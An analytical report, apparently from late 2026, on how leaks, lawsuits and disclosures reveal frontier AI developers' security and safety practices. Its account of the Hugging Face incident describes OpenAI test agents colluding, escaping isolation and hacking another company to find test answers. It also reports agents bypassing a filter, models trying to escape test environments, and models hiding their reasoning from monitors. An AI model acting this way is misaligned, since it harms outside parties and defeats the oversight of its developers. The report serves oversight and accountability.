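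According to the five sources, OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a service for storing code, and Slack, a workplace messaging service. One source and OpenAI both said the company had since restricted access to sensitive work.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not hold all of its code or the critical details of its models, including their weights. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, added that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states.

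OpenAI's reply and the sources' account can both be true, because the sources were describing who could read code and research documents, while OpenAI was describing where it does not keep weights. If both are true, the leak is evidence that OpenAI protected its research secrets poorly, at least for a time, but neither the leak nor the reply shows who could copy the weights. OpenAI ruled out one location and did not say how it protects weights elsewhere.

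Although Reuters showed no documents, its account deserves considerable weight. Five people described the same problem, one of them also mentioned an improvement, and OpenAI did not deny that it kept much of its code together. The account also fits other reports. Aschenbrenner had written to the board after the 2023 intrusion, and The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) had described further warnings in September. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote under his own name that competition was too tense for AI leaders to "sacrifice velocity for security".

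The account is less reliable as a guide to OpenAI's security at the end of 2026. Two people told Reuters that the company had begun to change its approach. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, had taken charge of securing its internal systems. One of them said Sottiaux had moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August. A company is unlikely to move so many engineers to fix a minor problem, so the reported move supports the earlier complaints. It also suggests that some of the weaknesses behind them may no longer exist.

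### The recording device

On 9 October 2026, nearly four weeks before the Reuters story, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The engineer, a Saudi national who had joined the company in July 2025, was charged with intercepting, or trying to intercept, conversations. On about 30 September, OpenAI staff had found a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company worked out that someone had installed it about two days before.

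The criminal complaint says that people in the room often discussed confidential research, product plans and OpenAI's dealings with governments, and that the engineer was not authorized to take part in those meetings. In a later filing, prosecutors said he had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that agents arrested him three days before he was due to fly there on a one-way ticket.

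None of this is proven. Forlini (2026) reported in *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* that the engineer's lawyer used those words and said the ticket was prepaid. The engineer was free on bond by 25 November, and his lawyer looked forward to defending the case, according to *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026).

OpenAI dismissed the engineer and said that "at this time" it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The FBI was still investigating, so the company could hardly have said more. The statement reports only what OpenAI had found, so its value depends on whether the company would have noticed if someone had copied the weights.

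If the allegations are true, an insider tried to record executives' conversations, and OpenAI caught him within days. The case therefore bears on the promise to guard against insiders, but he allegedly wanted spoken information. The case became public when prosecutors published the complaint after OpenAI went to the FBI, not through a leak. Similarly, in an earlier insider case, the US Department of Justice accused a Google engineer of stealing the company's AI trade secrets while secretly working for himself and two companies in China. Employers who discover a spy have reason to call the police, and a prosecution can then produce dated evidence and photographs, which the anonymous accounts of OpenAI's security have lacked.

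### Anthropic's drafts and the Mythos model

Anthropic's trouble in 2026 began with a mistake in its web publishing system. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files, including images and PDFs, where anyone could find them. One was a draft blog post about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos. The draft described the model's cybersecurity risks as unprecedented, according to Fortune (2026).

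Anthropic closed public access to the files after Fortune called. It blamed "human error" in setting up the publishing system and described the files as early drafts of material it was considering publishing. It also confirmed that it was testing the new model with a group of early customers.

This was an accidental exposure, not a leak, and it revealed a developer's own opinion, before release, that a model was unusually dangerous. Leaks have rarely revealed this. We can learn very little from the exposure about the security of weights, because a system for publishing blog posts has no need to hold them, and the people who run it are probably not the people who guard the model. Early in 2026, Anthropic also accidentally exposed source code for one of its products. This kind of code sends a user's requests to a model running on servers elsewhere and handles the answers, so someone who had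 the code would still not have the weights.

In April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported a more serious case. A small group in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced a release limited to a small number of companies. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had seen. According to The Next Web, the group also gave Bloomberg's reporters screenshots and a live demonstration. Its members were interested in unreleased AI models, and the unnamed person said they had used Mythos regularly, though not for cybersecurity.

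Anthropic told SiliconANGLE (2026) that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond that environment or affected its core systems. The Next Web reported that an employee of an Anthropic contractor appeared to have been involved.

Using a model is different from having its weights. A person who reaches Mythos through a vendor's account can ask it questions and keep the answers, but the model stays on computers that Anthropic or its partners control. Anthropic can close the account and may have records of the requests, but it could not shut off a stolen copy or record the requests made to it. No source reported a theft of weights, so the promise most clearly at issue was the restriction on who could use the model.

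Even so, Bloomberg's report is the clearest evidence in any of these cases that a safeguard had failed. The Reuters sources could only describe OpenAI's security, but the Mythos users could show a reporter that they had bypassed the restriction while it was supposed to be working. Equally strong proof about weights would have to come from someone who had a stolen copy and was willing to demonstrate it. Anthropic replied that it was investigating "a report", which suggests that it may have learned of the group from journalists. If so, its monitoring had missed people who regularly used its most restricted model.

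### From weak surroundings to weights

The cases at OpenAI and Anthropic give some reason to worry about the security of model weights, although none directly involved weights. The same executives decide how much to spend on protecting code, documents and weights. If they put speed ahead of security in one area, they may have done so in the others. Researchers also need to work with a model's weights while they develop it, so a company cannot lock the weights away, and strict controls slow down the staff whom executives want to move fast. OpenAI's history of ignored complaints should therefore somewhat lower an outsider's confidence that its weights are secure.

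Leaks of documents and messages are limited evidence of how well a company protects its model weights. Companies tend to put their strongest protection around their most valuable assets, so one with lax rules for documents may still have strict rules for weights. The weights of a large model also take up far more space than a chat message or a design document, which makes it easier to notice someone moving them.

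The leaks also come from people who saw only part of the company. Any engineer who used OpenAI's shared code store could see how much it revealed. Few engineers would have had a reason to learn how the company guarded its weights, and those who did would mostly work in security. The engineers could have made every complaint that Reuters reported even if OpenAI protected its weights very well, and they might not have known if the protection was poor.

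### What the companies have published

Wang and colleagues scored what companies had published themselves by the end of 2024. Three of their 30 indicators concerned weights, covering cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats and limits on access. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on all the indicators, agreed on about 76% of the scores and settled the others in discussion with their co-authors.

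With 16 companies and three indicators, there were 48 points available for weight security. The companies earned eight.

| Company | Points for weight security (out of 3) | Score on all eight commitments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 2 | 80% |
| Google | 1 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 2 | 73% |
| Amazon | 1 | 67% |
| Meta | 0 | 67% |
| Ten other companies | 0 | 13% to 53% |

The paper's abstract gives an average score of 17% for weight security, which matches eight points out of 48. Its results section gives 22.9%, which doesn't match the scores it describes for individual companies. By either figure, weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws had the second lowest, at 34%. Labelling AI-generated sound and images had the highest, at 92%, but many companies passed automatically because they made no models of that kind.

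A zero means only that a company published too little evidence, not that its security was poor. Some signatories mostly do not develop models, so they may have had few weights to protect, and the researchers thought the promise was a poor fit for them.

The need for secrecy doesn't fully excuse companies that do have weights to protect for disclosing so little. For each of the three indicators, at least one company had published enough to earn the point. Only Anthropic indicated that it had an insider-risk programme, and a thief learns very little from that. Wang and colleagues concluded that other companies could probably disclose more without making their weights less secure.

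High scores need the same caution. OpenAI and Microsoft earned their points by stating that they had a secure research environment and a system to control access. The researchers checked that the statements existed, not that the controls worked. OpenAI therefore shared the top score for weight security, although according to Reuters's sources its staff had been warning executives about lax controls throughout the period the study covered. The two findings are compatible because the study gave credit for published statements about weights, while the staff were complaining about code and documents.

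The point OpenAI missed was for detecting insider threats. It may have had a detection programme by the end of 2024 but not published enough about it. By October 2026 it could evidently find a hidden recorder within about two days and identify a suspect. But staff found that device in a conference room, and neither the prosecution nor the leaks show how quickly OpenAI would notice an employee copying a model.

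## Internal use of unreleased models

AI developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and some models are never released. Until 2026, leaks revealed almost nothing about this use. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most public information about the incident came from Hugging Face, OpenAI and investigators OpenAI invited in. Insiders later revealed that employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months earlier.

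### Why internal use matters

Staff at AI companies use unreleased models to write code, run experiments and produce training data for later models, so a fault in one model can spread. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that a model with unintended goals could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in the company's code or corrupt its successors' training data. An attacker who tampered with the model could cause the same damage. Insiders could also misuse a powerful model without outside oversight.

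Outsiders have no direct way to notice such problems because only staff and chosen partners can use an unreleased model. By contrast, anyone could open an account and test Meta's chatbots.

The public statements that Charnock and colleagues cite are general. OpenAI said its researchers had used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug a training run for Codex. Anthropic said its staff had widely used Mythos during the later stages of the model's development, and that it had made them four times as productive on average. These statements show that unreleased models already do important work, but they don't show how much of that work a person checks.

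The law adds little to what the public can learn about internal use. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for developers to describe how they have used a model, including to develop or test other models. Under California's SB 53, developers report to the state on internal risks. But neither specifies what developers should disclose about internal use or what they should make public.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose what the models can do, how staff use them, which safeguards apply and who oversees them. A developer would state, for example, whether its models work for minutes, hours or days without human direction. It would also state what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to make a model fool its monitors.

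Developers could object that disclosure would reveal their research strategy to competitors, or that a misaligned model could use published details of the safeguards to evade them. Charnock and colleagues answer that developers could publish summaries and give the details to regulators and auditors. They concede that this would not remove the risk to a developer's reputation, which may be the main reason companies say so little.

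Such disclosures would also make leaks more useful. Suppose a developer said that experts review 90% of changes to its training process, but a leaked log showed that they reviewed 40%. The log would prove the statement false. Without that statement, the same log would show only a practice that some people consider careless.

### Answers to a questionnaire

The Future of Life Institute used a questionnaire to obtain information that leaks had not revealed. It asked five developers (OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) whether outside safety tests had finished before or after "broad internal deployment". The published table has only three answers. OpenAI chose "after", another company chose "before", and a third chose "partial", meaning that before broad internal use, outsiders had finished testing hacking ability, scheming (secretly pursuing goals the developer did not intend)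 and situational awareness (such as recognising a test). According to the institute's summer 2026 index, only OpenAI disclosed this timing, so the other two answers may come from a different edition.

OpenAI admitted that its staff had widely used a model before outsiders finished checking it. This did not break the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which commits OpenAI to outside evaluations only when it decides that a deployment warrants them and when they are available and feasible.

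The institute also asked how much safety testing companies require before broad internal use. One company had no formal requirements, while another required the same effort as for a public release. OpenAI pointed to its rule for models at the "Critical" level and said it had no such model at the time.

Another question listed possible safeguards for internal use. One company said it restricted access to "helpful-only" models, which rarely refuse requests, and kept records of all internal use for at least 30 days. But in the published answers, no company said it analysed all internal use for abnormal activity or monitored it live. OpenAI's lack of monitoring became crucial in July 2026.

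Companies chose their own answers to the questionnaire, so it cannot establish whether those answers were true. But several developers received the same question, which allows a comparison that a leak from one company does not.

### The India test

A much earlier disclosure about an unreleased model came in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early GPT-4 model in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later acknowledged that its Bing search engine had run small tests with an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

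Kokotajlo spoke under his own name, so his claim was testimony rather than a leak. It was easier to settle than most claims about unreleased models because the only question was whether the board had approved the tests. Microsoft confirmed the main point when it changed its reply, and The New Yorker's 2026 account of how an OpenAI board member learned of the missing review is consistent with it.

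But the India test was a limited release to users. Microsoft had put an unreleased model into a search engine that members of the public were using, so people outside both companies saw its output. When only staff use a model, outsiders don't see what it produces.

### How the Hugging Face incident became public

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI said that its own models had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company disclosed its involvement the next day.

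The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. They were meant to work in isolation, but they began to cooperate and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to their test. OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to a research model it had never intended to release. System cards normally accompany releases, so they might never have mentioned it.

The first leak soon followed, in a Reuters story of 24 July in which sources said that OpenAI had taken a week to notice the break-in. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) cited the story in a letter to OpenAI on behalf of several states. OpenAI's timeline, which dates the main break-in to 11 July and the alert to 19 July, later supported the sources' claim.

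OpenAI published its full account on 26 August, and it was more damaging than the early leak. One of its teams had seen signs of unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what those signs meant, and OpenAI resumed the tests after making repairs. The company had software that could check the models' written reasoning for dangerous plans, but was not using it on these tests. OpenAI estimated that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

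Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both outside AI safety organisations, also investigated. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

Jackson and Ford (2026) point out serious limits to the inquiry in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. OpenAI restricted it to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the company's discovery of the attack. The inquiry's researchers received a much fuller set of data only near the end. Because they had more than a million messages to examine and could not use the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6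 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident.

METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The inquiry is good evidence of how the agents behaved during those weeks, but much weaker evidence of whether OpenAI's managers followed the company's rules, since that was not its subject.

Disclosure was largely up to the companies. California's law did not require OpenAI to report the incident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that European rules may not cover the research model at all.

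Outsiders soon found more incidents. METR had already documented dozens across the major developers, and after the Hugging Face attack it called for companies to log incidents and investigate the worst, as The Decoder reported. In September, a report based on data from the research firm Transluce found that OpenAI agents had made more than 16,000 requests to a United Nations data site between April and June and had bypassed a filter meant to stop them. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) summarises this and other press reports from that month. OpenAI itself disclosed dozens of cases in which agents had sent data to outside websites, including 53 images that users had given to ChatGPT.

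Almost all these cases became public because an agent had reached someone else's system. The owners had their own records and reasons to speak up. If a model had sabotaged an experiment or corrupted training data inside OpenAI, nobody outside the company would have had any record of it.

### What insiders added in the autumn

The news site Axios published a much larger figure on 26 September. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The figure came from unnamed sources, and the story describes no internal document that supports it.

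The sources defined an incident very broadly, as any case in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The definition covered failed and successful attempts, both in the real world and in internal tests, some of which were red-teaming exercises meant to provoke misbehaviour. Most incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

Companies run so many tests that a large total is unsurprising under that definition. Anthropic had reported that its Claude Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a restricted test environment in 1.5% of runs, in experiments where it could not otherwise finish the task. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 incidents. The leaked figure shows that misbehaviour in tests was common and that the companies had a great deal to review, but not that there were tens of thousands of attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

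Neither company disputed the figure in the replies Mills reported. OpenAI said it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Altman admitted on X that its review had "not been as fast as we would have liked" and said the Hugging Face attack was the most severe incident the company had seen. Anthropic had commissioned an outside organisation to examine its models' behaviour.

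Three days later, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed senior executives months before the attack, worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures in response.

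This was the strongest leak about internal use, because reporters had seen the emails. OpenAI had already admitted in August that its monitors were not running on the tests. According to the emails, executives had also received a warning about monitoring and had prioritised the schedule. In the same story, employees and independent security researchers said that OpenAI more generally did not prioritise security. But readers did not see the full correspondence, and the claim that nothing changed afterwards comes only from the employees.

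The emails discuss a risk and don't count incidents. Even if OpenAI had followed the employees' advice, better monitoring might not have stopped the attack. But OpenAI's own estimate suggests monitoring would have had a good chance of stopping it, because security staff would have had a day's warning.

On 24 November, Axios published another story about unreleased models, based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some wanted to keep those models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

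The story's many sources make it good evidence that employees were worried, but it is weaker evidence about the models because readers cannot see the tests behind the sources' opinions. Sources said that some advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for human monitors. That would be a serious problem for OpenAI, which relies on reading its models' reasoning to catch dangerous behaviour. The sources did not say how often this happened, which models did it, or under what conditions.

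An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. If developers do keep their strongest models internal, disclosures about internal use will matter more, because no release will prompt a system card.

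### Did OpenAI break its safety framework?

One clause in the *Preparedness Framework* is directly relevant to the July tests. It requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model that reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity. The framework can also cover agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones.

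The research model had probably reached the High level, which includes models that can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company without human direction. But the model's actions in July do not show what OpenAI had concluded about it beforehand.

It is much less clear whether the tests were a "deployment". OpenAI could argue that it was examining the model, not using it. Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model as one that does important work for the developer, such as writing code or evaluating other models. A model that is only being tested does not obviously fit this definition. Other researchers' broader definition covers any system that only the developer's organisation can use. Depending on the definition, the most serious known incident with an unreleased model may not count as internal deployment.

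OpenAI and its critics also disagree about when the clause applies. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated California's law by failing to apply these safeguards to another model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards weren't needed because the model lacked "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode rejected OpenAI's interpretation and accused the company of refusing to admit that it had not followed its plan.

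Both sides can point to the framework's text. Its list of safeguards for High models doesn't mention autonomy, but its description of the risk from those models does. OpenAI's defence would be harder to apply to the July tests, in which agents pursued their goals for days without human direction.

Finally, someone would have to show that the safeguards were inadequate by the framework's standard. OpenAI has admitted that it left out protections its released products have, and that its monitors were not running. But the framework allows the company to rely partly on restricting what a model can access, and OpenAI says it had tested the isolation of these models. The company's Safety Advisory Group judges whether such safeguards are sufficient. The group could have judged wrongly without breaking the framework, but skipping a required assessment would clearly break it.

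Under the framework's stricter rule for models at the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company placed at that level, on 1 September. So by OpenAI's classifications, the rule did not apply to the research model in July.

The evidence makes a breach plausible but does not prove one. No one has leaked the assessment of the research model's abilities, the report on its safeguards or the Safety Advisory Group's decision, if these documents exist. OpenAI promises in its framework to document the group's decisions and to let employees request a summary of test results and recommendations, with some limits, so many insiders may be able to check whether OpenAI followed the procedure.

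The autumn leaks do not show that OpenAI breached its framework. The framework sets no maximum number of incidents, so the number Axios reported, in the tens of thousands, cannot breach it. It also does not require employees to agree that a model is safe. The emails come closer to showing a breach, because OpenAI promises to track and investigate reported violations of the framework. If the two employees reported a violation and nobody investigated, that would be a breach. But The New York Times described the emails as expressing concern about monitoring, which is not necessarily a report of a violation.

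California took a different legal route on 16 November, when it sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not cite SB 53, although an unfair competition claim can rest on a violation of another law. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. If OpenAI said this about the tests in question, its admission about the monitors would be strong evidence that the assurance was false.

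The state also alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*) and that OpenAI had disclosed only 28 of these incidents (Focal News, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies*). The state says OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's August timeline attributes the discovery to an alert from its own monitoring. The lawsuit could bring out the internal records that would settle this. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

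### What OpenAI has promised since

Two days after California sued, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards during research, use by employees and public release. It is much more specific about internal use than the 2025 framework. Models and their safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

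| OpenAI's stated practice, November 2026 (EconoTimes) | What happened earlier | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors track all activity by its most capable research models | Monitors did not run on the July tests (OpenAI) | Records of a run without a monitor |
| Work pauses automatically if a research model reaches the internet | On 20 September, staff had to stop a training run by hand (Parekh) | Records of a run that continued after an alert |
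| OpenAI tests a model's behaviour and its monitors before employees use it outside the research environment | Outside tests finished only after broad internal use (Future of Life Institute) | Employee access that began before OpenAI's own tests |

A single leaked log might contradict one of these statements, but few people would have access to such a log or understand it. The new statements also do not cover everything. According to EconoTimes, the policy has outside parties test models for public release, but OpenAI has not promised that this testing will finish before its employees start using a model.

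The training run of 20 September shows how precise promises make failures easier to spot. In its August account, OpenAI said it expected staff to respond to the most severe alerts by pausing the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Less than a month later, its monitoring flagged an agent that had escaped its test environment. The alert came within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the training, according to press reports that Parekh summarises.

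If this alert was among the most severe, OpenAI missed its own target by about two hours. It may not have been, because the August account did not define "most severe" and the agent gained only limited internet access. The 30-minute rule was also an expectation in a blog post, not a clause of the framework. Still, no leak about internal use has allowed such an exact comparison of a stated rule with recorded conduct.

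OpenAI now says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of receiving an instruction, not including the time staff need to decide. The automatic pause is the more important change because it would not depend on anyone deciding quickly.

Outsiders will also have more access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes discussions with employees and rules for publishing results. The assessors could obtain the logs that leakers have not supplied, and would have the skill to interpret them. The July inquiry shows that readers of their reports should check which period the assessors could examine, which models they could use and when they received the data.

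OpenAI employees can also flag safety incidents for possible public disclosure. If they and the company disagree about whether to disclose one, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This group of OpenAI leaders also recommends which safeguards a model needs, so it has a say in whether the public learns that those safeguards failed.

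## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers, October 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its inquiry. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. They replied that dealing with outside safety organisations had been part of their work. Whichever account is right, employees who know how OpenAI tests and monitors its models now have an example of how sharing that knowledge could lead to dismissal.

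### The White House accord

On 12 September, weeks before the dismissals, Altman said OpenAI would expand outside evaluators' access, as its rival Anthropic was doing, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). On 29 September, Greg Brockman signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for OpenAI, alongside President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

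Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control in the two-page accord. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee all of this. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, gives a similar summary of the terms.

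None of the four layers specifies what an evaluator may see, which employees may talk to it, or what they may discuss. A company could therefore hire an evaluator, in keeping with the accord, and still dismiss an employee for telling that evaluator too much.

### What the researchers say

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. Its sources said the three were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). The researchers say they did not give the story to the press. If that is true, it came from another leak or from someone the company had authorised to talk.

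On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the OpenAI bodies that oversee safety. They wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. The Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was still developing its internal policies for it "in real time". Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they then stood. He added on X that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him because of the way he communicated with METR, but had not told him what he had said wrong or when.

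Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep models "monitorable", so that their written reasoning still reveals what they are doing. According to the letter, he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations.

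Wang's case was different. She said OpenAI's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. In the letter, the researchers say Wang had permission to use the inbox for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

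The three also denied leaking to The Information, which had published a story on 1 September about a technique behind GPT-6 Astra that raised security concerns. They argued that they had no motive, because the story undermined their efforts to get companies to limit designs that are harder to monitor. Their denial is plausible, but outsiders have no evidence for it beyond the researchers' own statements.

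### What OpenAI says

OpenAI responded on X on 9 October. The company said it had dismissed the three researchers after "a thorough investigation" found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

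OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations to give outside evaluators the access OpenAI had promised, keep models monitorable and tell staff clearly how they may work with outside organisations. The leader wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

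The two accounts agree on more than the public argument suggests. Nobody disputes that Wang opened the email or that Korbak and Balesni talked extensively to outsiders. Wang says the reason for her dismissal had nothing to do with METR, which fits OpenAI's claim that the problem went beyond evaluators. Korbak's account is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's. He says his contact with METR was the only reason he heard, but Forlini notes that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Fortune.

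The main disagreement is over the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say some were still being written. Dated copies of those policies would help settle this, but OpenAI did not publish them with its statements. It also did not say what information was involved, who received it, or whether anyone was harmed. These omissions make its account hard to check, though an employer has legitimate reasons not to discuss former staff in detail, including their privacy and the risk of a lawsuit. The researchers mention a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo, but say that OpenAI never raised it with them.

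METR would know what Korbak sent it, but it declined to comment to NPR. Since METR needs OpenAI's cooperation for future inquiries, its silence is poor evidence for either side.

Four days after the letter, Karl Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah reached a harsher conclusion in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), arguing that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. The commentary is advocacy by people who say they have worked inside a leading AI company and help AI whistleblowers speak out. Their argument assumes that contact with evaluators was the real reason for the firings, which OpenAI denies and which does not fit the reason Wang says she was given.

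The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but in November OpenAI named METR as one of four organisations that would assess its models from inside the company. This supports OpenAI's statement that it still wanted outside scrutiny, although a company can welcome evaluators and still punish employees who speak to them too freely.

### Earlier dismissals

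Outsiders have struggled to judge earlier dismissals at OpenAI for the same reason. Leopold Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo about weak security and says the company gave him an official warning for it. He says that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi treats this as damning if true. OpenAI told The New York Times in 2024 that Aschenbrenner's concerns had not led to his departure.

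In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, say that almost nobody can prove whether this was retaliation. They are campaigning for new laws, and Koch also co-wrote the Fortune commentary, but they are right about this. Colleagues deciding whether to speak up cannot tell either, and may assume it was retaliation.

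### Why some leakers are easier to find

A leaker's risk of dismissal depends heavily on how many people know the secret. Leaks of widely held documents, such as OpenAI's exit papers or Meta's chatbot rules, are hard to trace. But perhaps only a dozen people know the result of a particular safety test or the details of a security flaw, so a leaker is easier to identify.

Suppose twelve employees know that a model failed a test. A reporter publishes the score and mentions an objection raised in a meeting. Company records show that five of the twelve opened the results file that month, and only two of those five attended the meeting, so the company has two suspects. It may not need to prove which one talked, because California employers can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't illegal. A considerate leaker also has to weigh the risk that an innocent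 colleague could lose their job.

A reporter can protect a source by leaving out the score, the date and the meeting, but those details would let readers authenticate the story and compare it with the developer's commitments. A story that says only something like "insiders worry that testing is inadequate" is safer to publish but much harder to use as proof of a breach.

Developers that keep their promises to limit access and run insider-threat programmes are better protected against spies but harder to check through leaks. Fewer people can reveal that a safeguard has failed, and the developer has a record of what each of them opened.

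The legal risk also depends on what is leaked. A company can sue someone who discloses a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A test method or the design of a security system might well qualify, but a rule about flirting chatbots probably wouldn't. US labour law also protects many employees who discuss their terms of employment, even with the press. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but not to people who tell a reporter.

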